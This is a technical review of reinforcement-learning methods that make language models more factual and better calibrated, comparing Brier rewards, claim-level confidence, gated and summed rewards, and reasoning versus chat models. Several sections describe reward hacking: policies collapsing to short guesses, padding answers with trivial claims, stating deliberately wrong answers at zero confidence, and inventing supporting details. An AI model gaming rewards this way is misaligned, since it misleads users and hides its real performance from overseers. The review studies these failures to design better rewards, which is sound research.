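Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the system shows the answer only if c is above a threshold and otherwise says "I don't know".

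The Brier rule gives the model a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, reporting 1.0 earns 0.70 and reporting 0.5 earns 0.75. The rule is strictly proper, which means that reporting the true probability always earns the highest average score.

The average Brier score changes with the reported confidence c at a rate of 2(q − c), where q is the probability that the model's answer is correct. If the model reports 0 on a question it gets right 95% of the time, the slope is 1.9, so training pushes the confidence up strongly. Every rollout also contains an answer that the verifier can check, so refusals can't hide the model's ability.

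The Brier rule has a flaw if it is the only reward. A model that reports its true chance q earns 1 − q(1 − q) on average. This is 0.79 when q is 0.3 but 1 when q is 0, so on a hard question the model can score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness fixes this:

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Plus 1 for a correct answer | Plus 2 for a correct answer |
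|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With a bonus of 1, higher accuracy always increases the reward, but the slope of reward against accuracy is zero when the model is never right. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a bonus above 1 and use 2 in their experiments.

After training this way on the same mixture of questions, the 1.5B model cleared the 82% confidence threshold on about 80% of easy questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% and 94% on these measures. A small added component computed these confidences from the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show whether the model could learn to state its confidence in words.

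The reward also has to vary with confidence at every level. When Che and colleagues simulated a Brier reward that did not vary with confidence below the threshold, the learned confidence drifted to the threshold and stayed there.

### Learning to state confidence in words

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained models with a similar reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Apart from a constant, this is the Brier reward with a bonus of 1. They prove that a model earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability of being correct. A logarithmic score would not give the same guarantee, because its penalties are unlimited and can make an answer that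 is certain to be wrong the safest choice.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified GRPO and no KL penalty. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level.

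The table gives accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The other tasks are six sets of questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
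| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR, no written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by at most a point. Most of the improvement remained when Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, so it came mainly from the reward. Skipping the analysis also more than halved the length of the model's output on HotpotQA. The weaker correctness bonus caused no visible problems, probably because the model's chance of being right was seldom close to zero.

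A calibrated model gives as many wrong answers as before unless the system withholds the low-confidence ones. How well withholding works depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and RLCR was only moderately good at that. On HotpotQA, it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one in 69% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens in the model trained only for correctness did slightly better, at 72%. On the other tasks, RLCR scored 68% against 60% for that method.

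Direct training to refuse may also be more effective when it doesn't collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their mathematics models with an RLCR-style model, withholding its answers when its confidence fell below the appropriate threshold. The two approaches scored about the same when errors weren't penalized, and the models trained to refuse scored higher when errors were. But the researchers had to train a separate model for each penalty. When they trained one model and stated the penalty in the prompt, its refusal rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. With RLCR, a developer can change the threshold without retraining.

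### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A single confidence score for a whole biography would be of little use, since the birthplace may be certain even when the birth date is a guess. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) therefore trains a model to list its claims with a confidence score for each. A system can then drop the doubtful claims and write the answer from the rest. The method, CURE, trains confidence and accuracy in separate stages.

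The policy is first trained on format and relevance. A larger model then corrects the confidences in the policy's outputs but leaves the claims unchanged, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the corrected versions. Because the claims are the same in both versions, the policy learns only about confidence.

GRPO then improves the claims themselves. Each supported claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each unsupported one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth adding only if it has more than a 60% chance of being supported, the same threshold as in Kang and colleagues' reward. Training ignores the tokens that express confidence, which protects what the policy learned from DPO.

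Liu and Wang used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the training questions from Chen and colleagues at Meta. CURE's factual precision was 84.4% on FactBench, 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on biographies, compared with 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1% for the Meta group's model. This is a large advantage, but the scores are not fully comparable because VeriScore extracted the claims from the Meta model's answers, whereas CURE's model listed its own. A model that writes its own claims can phrase them so that they are easy to check.

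The confidences became somewhat more informative on FactBench, where supported claims had higher confidence than unsupported ones in 66.7% of comparisons, up from 54.1% for confidences based on the starting model's token probabilities. On biographies, the figure fell slightly, from 69.1% to 67.6%.

A failed experiment by Liu and Wang is the result most relevant to Che and colleagues' proposal. They also tried adding a Brier score for each claim to the GRPO reward, so that one stage would train accuracy and confidence together. Precision on FactBench reached 83.9%, almost as high as with the full method, but about 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9. Supported claims had higher confidence scores than unsupported ones in at most 62.1% of comparisons.

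Liu and Wang give two reasons. First, as training made more of the claims correct, high confidence became right most of the time. Second, GRPO compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in accuracy outweigh differences in calibration. The combined reward also gives a false claim with zero confidence the full Brier score of 1 and subtracts only a fixed penalty of 0.6 per claim, so the policy gains 0.4 by adding such a claim. A Brier score that works for one short answer can therefore reward padding when a developer sums it over many claims.

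## Combining factuality with task rewards and controls on length

Liu and Wang's combined reward failed because gains in one term offset losses in another. This can happen whenever a developer adds rewards, as the Meta and Baidu groups both did. A developer can also multiply rewards, use a gate that counts one reward only when another is high enough, or follow a curriculum that introduces a reward partway through training.

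Suppose a policy can write either a full answer with some errors, which scores 0.7 for both usefulness and factuality, or a vague answer with no errors, which scores 0.45 for usefulness and 1.0 for factuality.

| Way of combining the scores | Full answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gate (factuality counts only if usefulness is at least 0.6) | 1.40 | 0.45 |
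| Curriculum, early (usefulness only) | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Curriculum, late (sum) | 1.40 | 1.45 |

Under the sum, a gain of 0.3 in factuality outweighs a loss of 0.25 in usefulness. Different weights would change how much factuality makes up for a given loss of usefulness, but the policy could still trade one for the other. A product favours balanced answers, but an excellent answer that fails the fact check gets no more reward than a useless one. The curriculum ends with the same reward as the sum, so it helps only if the policy learns good behaviour before that final stage and keeps it.

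### Why a sum drifts towards the easier reward

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analysed a policy that chooses between two behaviours. Working on the task earns the task reward most of the time, and chasing a side reward, such as one for brevity, earns that reward every time. If η is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that honest work otherwise succeeds, chasing the side reward pays more on average by

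$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

times the value of a single reward. With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, this is 0.09. The gap is small, but Li and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of GRPO it eventually moves the policy entirely to the side reward, even if the policy began by favouring the task.

They then trained Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives the share of test problems solved within four attempts and the average length in tokens.

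| Reward | Solved, 1.7B | Length | Solved, 4B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Sum, 90% of the weight on correctness | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Paid only if correct and short | 14.2% | 9 | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gate | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

Under either sum of the correctness and length rewards, the models stopped working through the problems and mostly guessed. Multiplying the two rewards, each of which is 0 or 1, rewards only answers that are both correct and short. This failed too, because a long correct solution received nothing while a lucky guess received the full reward. The gate gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct one, and 1 for a correct one that is also short. It preserved most of the accuracy and still shortened the solutions by a third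 or more.

Giving the side reward a small weight is unreliable because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all eight rollouts are wrong and two are short, the short ones get an advantage of +1.73 whether brevity is worth 0.5 or 0.001. GRPO can cancel the chosen penalty for wrong answers in much the same way. The 90/10 sum with a different side reward, for negative answers, barely harmed the 4B model but cut the 1.7B model's score to 4.0%. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but it also collapsed with equal weights. In theory it should tolerate a small enough weight on the side reward, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

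A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. At β = 0.01, training on the equal sum still collapsed, and at β = 1 the models learned almost nothing. No run used a value in between. The drift measurements suggest one reason the penalty might fail. In short runs on a single reward, the 1.7B model drifted about 3.5 nats per token when trained for brevity and 0.3 when trained for correctness. Over a whole response, however, that comes to about 31 nats for a nine-token guess and about 87 for a 300-token solution, so a penalty on the total would penalize the policy more for learning to solve problems than for learning to guess.

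These experiments covered only mathematics and programming, and the brevity limit was harsh for problems whose solutions usually took over 300 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B did not collapse under the equal sum. It still solved more than half of its easier problems, compared with 77% when trained on correctness alone. The Meta group's sum of precision and relevance also worked fairly well.

When a model is trained for both factuality and usefulness, factuality is probably the easier reward to earn, because a short or vague answer almost always earns it. This is a reason to reward factuality only when the answer is also useful.

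### Penalising errors only in good answers

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan that uses a gate of this kind. A judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria. Criterion i has a weight wᵢ between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults, and aᵢ is 1 if it applies to the answer and 0 if not. The task reward is

$$R_{\text{task}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_{w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

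which always lies between 0 and 1. Baichuan's previous model relied mainly on such criteria. Once a model meets the common ones, it tends to chase the remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which makes hallucinations more likely.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a multiple of the hallucination rate (the share of claims that are false or unsupported) from the reward. But the policy can lower this rate by padding its answer with true but trivial statements, which also raises factual precision, or avoid the penalty by writing less.

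To prevent dilution, the Baichuan team groups claims that mean the same thing, keeps one from each group, and weights it by

$$w(c) = \max_j \cos(E_c, E_{s_j})$$

where E turns a text into a vector and the s_j are the sentences of the answer. The factuality term is then

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_c w(c)\, I(c)}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

with I(c) equal to 1 if the evidence refutes the claim or is inconclusive, and 0 if it supports the claim.

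The grouping should stop a policy from repeating one true statement in different words. The weights are meant to make errors in core medical statements count most, but the formula measures how closely a claim resembles some sentence in the same answer, not its medical importance. "Sleep is good for your health", written as its own sentence, would get a weight near 1, while a dosage within a long sentence would probably get less. Suppose an answer has ten medical claims with weights of 0.8, two of them wrong. Adding ten true filler sentences with weights of 0.95 would cut the penalty from 0.20 to 0.09, slightly more than it would cut an unweighted error rate.

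Another part of the system may do more to discourage padding. The Baichuan team searches high-scoring answers for undesirable patterns and drafts criteria to penalize them, and human experts then check the criteria. The team adds a criterion to the reward when the pattern is common and removes it once the pattern has disappeared.

The complete reward includes the gate λ:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

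The next table shows how the gate opens, and the total reward for answers with weighted error rates of 8% and 20%.

| Task reward | Share of the penalty applied | Total, 8% errors | Total, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 8% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.87 | 0.75 |

This gate barely penalizes errors in weak answers, so the policy can learn to give good medical advice before errors reduce its reward much. The gate in *Multi-Reward Hacking* adds a bonus to good answers, whereas this one adds a penalty, so improving an answer can lower its total reward. If a fifth of the claims are bad, raising the task reward from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total from 0.78 to 0.72. This can happen whenever the weighted error rate exceeds 8%. In a version of the model trained without the factuality term, evidence refuted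 or failed to settle 8.3% of claims, so the problem could affect many answers with more errors than average.

The factuality term cut refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. Many of the errors that disappeared seem to have contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. After training, 44.9% of the remaining refuted claims matched those beliefs, a larger share than before.

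An ablation compared the gated method with a fixed penalty on the plain hallucination rate. Both reduced hallucinations to a similar level, about 3.5% for the gated method, but the fixed penalty severely lowered the HealthBench score. Training on the task reward alone gave the highest HealthBench score, but hallucinations rose to about 8%. This supports the combined method, but the experiment changed the weights and the gate together, so it can't separate their effects. A smaller fixed penalty might also have done better.

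To avoid thousands of searches per training step, the checking system reuses earlier verdicts for claims with the same or nearly the same meaning, which eliminates about 85% of searches. The Baichuan team acknowledges that the system can therefore treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in dosage, which matters in medicine.

The paper reports no KL coefficient for this stage. A later stage, in which one model learns from several specialised ones, uses a KL term to keep that model close to its teachers rather than to a frozen starting model.

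### Keeping long answers detailed

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, on a mix of short and long questions, with a separate reward for each type. They used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty.

On short questions, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an answer in the wrong format scores −0.2. Refusing therefore gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 10%. The results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, fit this threshold well. Before training, Qwen3-4B attempted 73% of the questions and got 4% of its attempts right. After training, it attempted 15% and got 12% of them right.

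MiMo became more cautious early in training. Its errors on trivia questions fell sharply in the first 40 steps, while most of the gain in correct answers came later. In a separate test, caution also depended on the prompt. Half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left this instruction out, the model never identified a question as unanswerable.

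The long questions train two different skills. To train faithfulness to a supplied text, the prompt includes a web page of about 8,000 to 20,000 tokens, and a judge model checks the answer against it. To train recall, the judge checks the answer against search results that the policy never sees. Wang and colleagues wrote the recall questions from trivia that MiMo had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so the model had at least partial knowledge of each subject. Both kinds of long question use the same formula:

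$$f = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\, p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\, p_{\text{density}}$$

The first term is 1 if the evidence supports every claim and 0 otherwise. The format penalty is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information, and 1 for one that gives only the answer.

This is stricter than the binary reward of Chen and colleagues, which accepts claims that the evidence doesn't mention. The strictness favours short answers, and the density penalty is too small to offset that. A bare answer that is certain to pass gets 0.8, so a detailed answer has a higher expected reward only if the chance that all its claims are supported is above 80%. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, a detailed answer can make at most four claims before it falls below that threshold.

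The table shows factual precision and the number of supported claims per answer before and after training.

| Test | Precision, MiMo | Supported claims, MiMo | Precision, Qwen | Supported claims, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied text | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

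Precision rose in every case, but detail fell in all but one. Detail fell most on questions about a supplied text, which contained all the information the model needed. Qwen's share of biographies with no unsupported claim rose from 5% to 44%, partly because this measure counts a refusal as correct and the trained model refused about 30% of the requests.

The density penalty was one of three methods Wang and colleagues tried to stop answers from getting shorter. It gave fairly stable accuracy, but the answers stayed short.

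Wang and colleagues also tried a win-rate reward, which added 1 if a judge found the answer more informative than one from the untrained model. The number of claims hardly rose. The researchers suspect that the judge, which was supposed to ignore accuracy, kept preferring the shorter answers because the untrained model's contained so many hallucinations.

The last remedy rewarded the number of claims in the answer divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, capped at 1. This made answers longer late in training but gave the lowest accuracy of the three remedies on all three long-form tests. One likely reason is that the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. An answer loses the factuality reward at its first unsupported claim, so adding more invented claims after that can only raise its score. The Meta group's detail term avoids this by counting only supported claims.

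Wang and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing factuality term with the share of supported claims. Precision improved slightly, but the share of answers without errors barely increased. They did not test a KL penalty, so its effect on detail is unknown. Training without one didn't consistently damage other skills. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, MiMo's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 52.5%, while Qwen's fell from 50.0% to 47.5%.

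### Introducing a reward partway through training

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested a curriculum on Search-R1, an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching Wikipedia until it answers a question. They wanted its reasoning to take account of what it had found. In one example, the agent read that a banker was the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, then wrote that it had found no information about Louisa Goldman's husband. Their reward is

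$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\, R_{\text{info}} + 0.02\, R_{\text{answer}}$$

R_info is a judge model's score for whether the reasoning uses the search results, and R_answer checks whether the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it. Both terms measure faithfulness rather than truth, since reasoning can be faithful to a source that is wrong.

In early experiments, adding the faithfulness terms from the start made the reasoning much more faithful but slightly lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy optimized for faithfulness before it had explored enough ways to find answers. They therefore trained on correctness alone for the first pass through the data, raised the other weights gradually over the next half pass, and then kept them constant. The table compares the approaches using only the correctness and R_info terms, averaged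 over seven question sets.

| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning uses the search results |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Both rewards from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Curriculum | 44.7% | 69.7% |

The curriculum gave the most correct answers, but the evidence of reward hacking is weak. Training with both rewards from the start was no less accurate than training on correctness alone and produced the most faithful reasoning. More than half of the curriculum's 1.4-point lead in accuracy comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions. Three repetitions of the curriculum gave almost identical averages, so the lead may still be real.

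Accuracy fell when Zhou and colleagues raised either faithfulness weight above 0.05, even though a correct answer still earned far more reward than a faithful one.

A reward term that seems harmless can do more damage than these. A later version of Search-R1 added a reward for correct formatting. Its accuracy was 43.6%, about the same as the original's, but only 36.3% of its reasoning used the search results. It often went from one search to the next without discussing what it had found.

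A low KL divergence is not always a good sign. The training curves show that when the R_info reward was present from the start, the policy stayed closer to its starting model and its outputs varied less than under the curriculum, which produced the better policy. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward limited exploration. A KL penalty is unlikely to fix that, because it discourages drift from the starting model and this policy had already drifted less.

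## Whether reasoning models make more factual errors than chat models

Many of the policies in these experiments write a chain of thought before they answer, so their results include any harm or benefit from reasoning. Isolating that effect requires looking at models not yet trained for factuality.

Reasoning models and chat models usually share an architecture. They differ in their training after pretraining and in the prompt format, which tells a model whether to think first. DeepSeek, for example, built its reasoning model R1 by further training the same pretrained network that underlies its chat model V3. Comparing R1 with V3 therefore mixes the effect of thinking with the effects of everything else DeepSeek did to R1. A fairer test is to switch thinking on and off in a hybrid model, which can answer in either mode.

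### Evidence that reasoning models do worse

Before training their own model, Chen and colleagues at Meta compared two reasoning models with their chat counterparts on the six sets of long-form questions they later used for testing. These are the averages:

| Model | Kind | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
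| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets, by 7 to 17 points, although GPT-4o preferred their answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because reinforcement learning for reasoning models has mostly rewarded mathematics and code rather than factuality.

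In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. They recombined pieces of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gives about these things is a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is the share of replies that don't abstain.

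When asked what an invented term means, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B offered an explanation 55% of the time at low reasoning effort, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did so 67% of the time. Four of the six general models in the main test did so less than 30% of the time. The reasoning models did much better when asked whether the thing existed, with error rates between 2% and 15%.

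Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, but they compare different models, and results vary widely within each kind. Google's Gemma 3-12B, a chat model, explained 87% of the invented terms and did worse than the reasoning models on every type of question. Thinking longer didn't seem to hurt. At medium effort, GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from 55% to 41%, although that figure covers only the replies it finished, and it often ran out of tokens at that setting.

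PhantomBench also can't show any benefit from better recall, because its questions are about invented concepts. It measures only how often a model answers, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. The models that abstained most on these questions also tended to abstain more on questions about common, real concepts.

An older, often-quoted result comes from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But o1 is also a reasoning model, so these figures are weak evidence about how reasoning models compare with chat models. OpenAI also reported that o3 was right more often than o1, 59% against 47%, and explained that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false.

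### Evidence that thinking helps recall

In experiments with hybrid models, however, thinking improved factual recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B 2,000 short factual questions from two sets, with thinking on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at large k, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Thinking therefore brought out correct answers that the models almost never gave without it.

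This is surprising because most of the questions need no reasoning in the usual sense. About 90% of the questions in one set ask for a single fact, and the more complex ones didn't clearly benefit more. Gekhman and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first is that a chain of thought acts as a **computational buffer**. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before answering, whatever the tokens mean. To test this, the researchers replaced each chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. The model's real chains of thought gave 27.9% and 56.9%.

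The extra computation itself must help, because many copies of the filler phrase led to consistently better results than one copy in the same thinking mode. The model's greater practice in that mode therefore can't fully explain the improvement. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined, and no amount of filler fully matched real thinking.

The second explanation is **factual priming**, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts from each chain of thought, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. Its chain of thought listed all ten kings, and when given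 only the first nine, it answered correctly. When given filler instead, it named the seventh king.

Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to these recalled facts. That may be right when a model has many attempts, but computation seems to play a larger role when it has only one, since filler alone then produced about three quarters of the gain on one set and more on the other. The effects of recall and computation probably overlap.

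The facts a model recalls while reasoning can be false. The researchers used a search-enabled model to check every extracted fact, then compared chains of thought with and without errors. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains without errors ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with errors. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of that gap could arise because hard questions produce errors in both the reasoning and the final answer. Comparing chains for the same question left a smaller gap, with a regression slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. Some of the rates used to fit that slope come from as few as ten chains, and the noise from such small samples also pulls a slope below 1. False intermediate facts could plausibly cause wrong answers, but this experiment shows only a correlation. The correlation could still be useful. In a simulation,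 keeping only chains with correct facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified.

### Stored facts and missing facts

If thinking helps a model recall facts it already knows, it should help little with facts the model never learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by evaluating 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

A fact counted as stored if the model could reproduce it, without thinking, when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. For instance, a model might say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each question, more than half of the model's gradable answers had to be correct.

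By this measure, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, but only 11–12% with thinking. Among models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those that were not stored. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 points for facts from rarely visited pages and by 11 points for facts from popular ones.

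Calderon and colleagues also found that models gave correct answers more consistently when thinking, which counts against the idea that thinking helps only by producing more varied guesses. However, their test may overstate how many facts models store, because the passage may help a model guess. Wikipedia also covers relatively prominent facts, so the near-complete storage they report probably doesn't extend to obscure case law or drug interactions.

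Neither of these studies provides much evidence about hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues counted correct answers, and Calderon and colleagues left abstentions out of their grades. A model could recall more facts with thinking and still make more false statements if it also attempted more questions.

### Accuracy, errors and attempts

The missing measurement is in Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 reasoning models on short factual questions, mostly with an instruction to answer only when sure, and recorded correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The three are related by

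$$\text{error rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times (1 - \text{accuracy on attempted questions})$$

where the error rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Thinking can change either factor. Six of the models can also answer with little or no thinking. The table shows how their results on SimpleQA changed when thinking was switched on. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means minimal effort, at which they wrote no measurable reasoning.

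| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 44% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 3% → 37% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 58% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 40% → 28% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 19% → 67% | 5% → 10% |
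| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 47% → 64% | 8% → 9% |

With thinking, GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more of both, because it attempted many more questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted barely changed. Whether thinking seems to help Gemini therefore depends on whether one counts correct answers or errors. The Qwen models recalled no more than they did without thinking, but they made fewer errors because they refused more often.

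The prompts weren't the same for every model. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 80% of questions when told to answer only if sure, so their prompts omitted that instruction. Claude's prompt in thinking mode also told it to use its whole token budget. The Qwen results may look inconsistent with the large gains Gekhman and colleagues found for Qwen3-32B, but that study used a larger model and up to 100 attempts per question, while the smaller models here refused about two thirds of the questions once they could think.

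Switching thinking on helped more than making models think for longer. Raising o4-mini's effort setting increased its reasoning tokens more than eightfold but barely changed its accuracy. On SimpleQA, going from low to high effort raised the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B, but lowered it by 4 for Grok-3 mini. The increase for GPT-5 nearly cancels the reduction in errors from switching thinking on.

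Whether more reasoning increased or reduced errors, the main cause was a change in how often the models attempted an answer. Of GPT-OSS-20B's new errors at high reasoning effort, 95% were on questions it had declined at low effort. Of the errors Grok-3 mini avoided by thinking longer, 93% became abstentions and the rest became correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues also read GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought and found something like confirmation bias. In one chain, the model first guessed that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure". The wrong final answer first appeared 17% of the way through the chain at high effort, against 46% at low effort. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages depend on the chain's length. If a chain is several times as long, an answer that appears after the same number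 of tokens will have a lower percentage.

### Why more thinking runs out of facts

Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with a theorem about information. Let c be a question, A its correct answer, p̂ the trained model and R̂ the answer the model finally gives after any amount of thinking. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the model can't consult any outside source, then

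$$I(A;\hat{R}\,|\,c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\,|\,c)$$

The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model did before it began to think. If m answers are equally likely beforehand, this puts a floor under the chance of failing to give the right one:

$$\Pr[\hat{R} \ne A \,|\, c] \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p}\,|\,c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday that the training data never mentioned, m is 365 and the information is zero, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however it reasons. The bound is loose, since the true figure is over 99%. Abstaining counts as a failure here, so the theorem limits how often the model can answer correctly but doesn't predict how many of its failures will be hallucinations.

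This is consistent with the experiments on recall. The model already contained the information about the tenth king of Nepal, and thinking helped to extract it. Once a short chain of thought has retrieved the stored information, further thinking mostly gives the model more opportunity to justify a guess.

The effect of more reasoning depends on whether the model has access to new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a set of hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without search, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

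### Long answers and the effect of training

These on-off experiments all use short questions, while the comparison by Chen and colleagues uses long answers. A model can make more or fewer claims in a long answer, so the number of claims corresponds to the attempt rate. Dividing the number of supported claims by precision gives a rough total number of claims for each of the six question sets.

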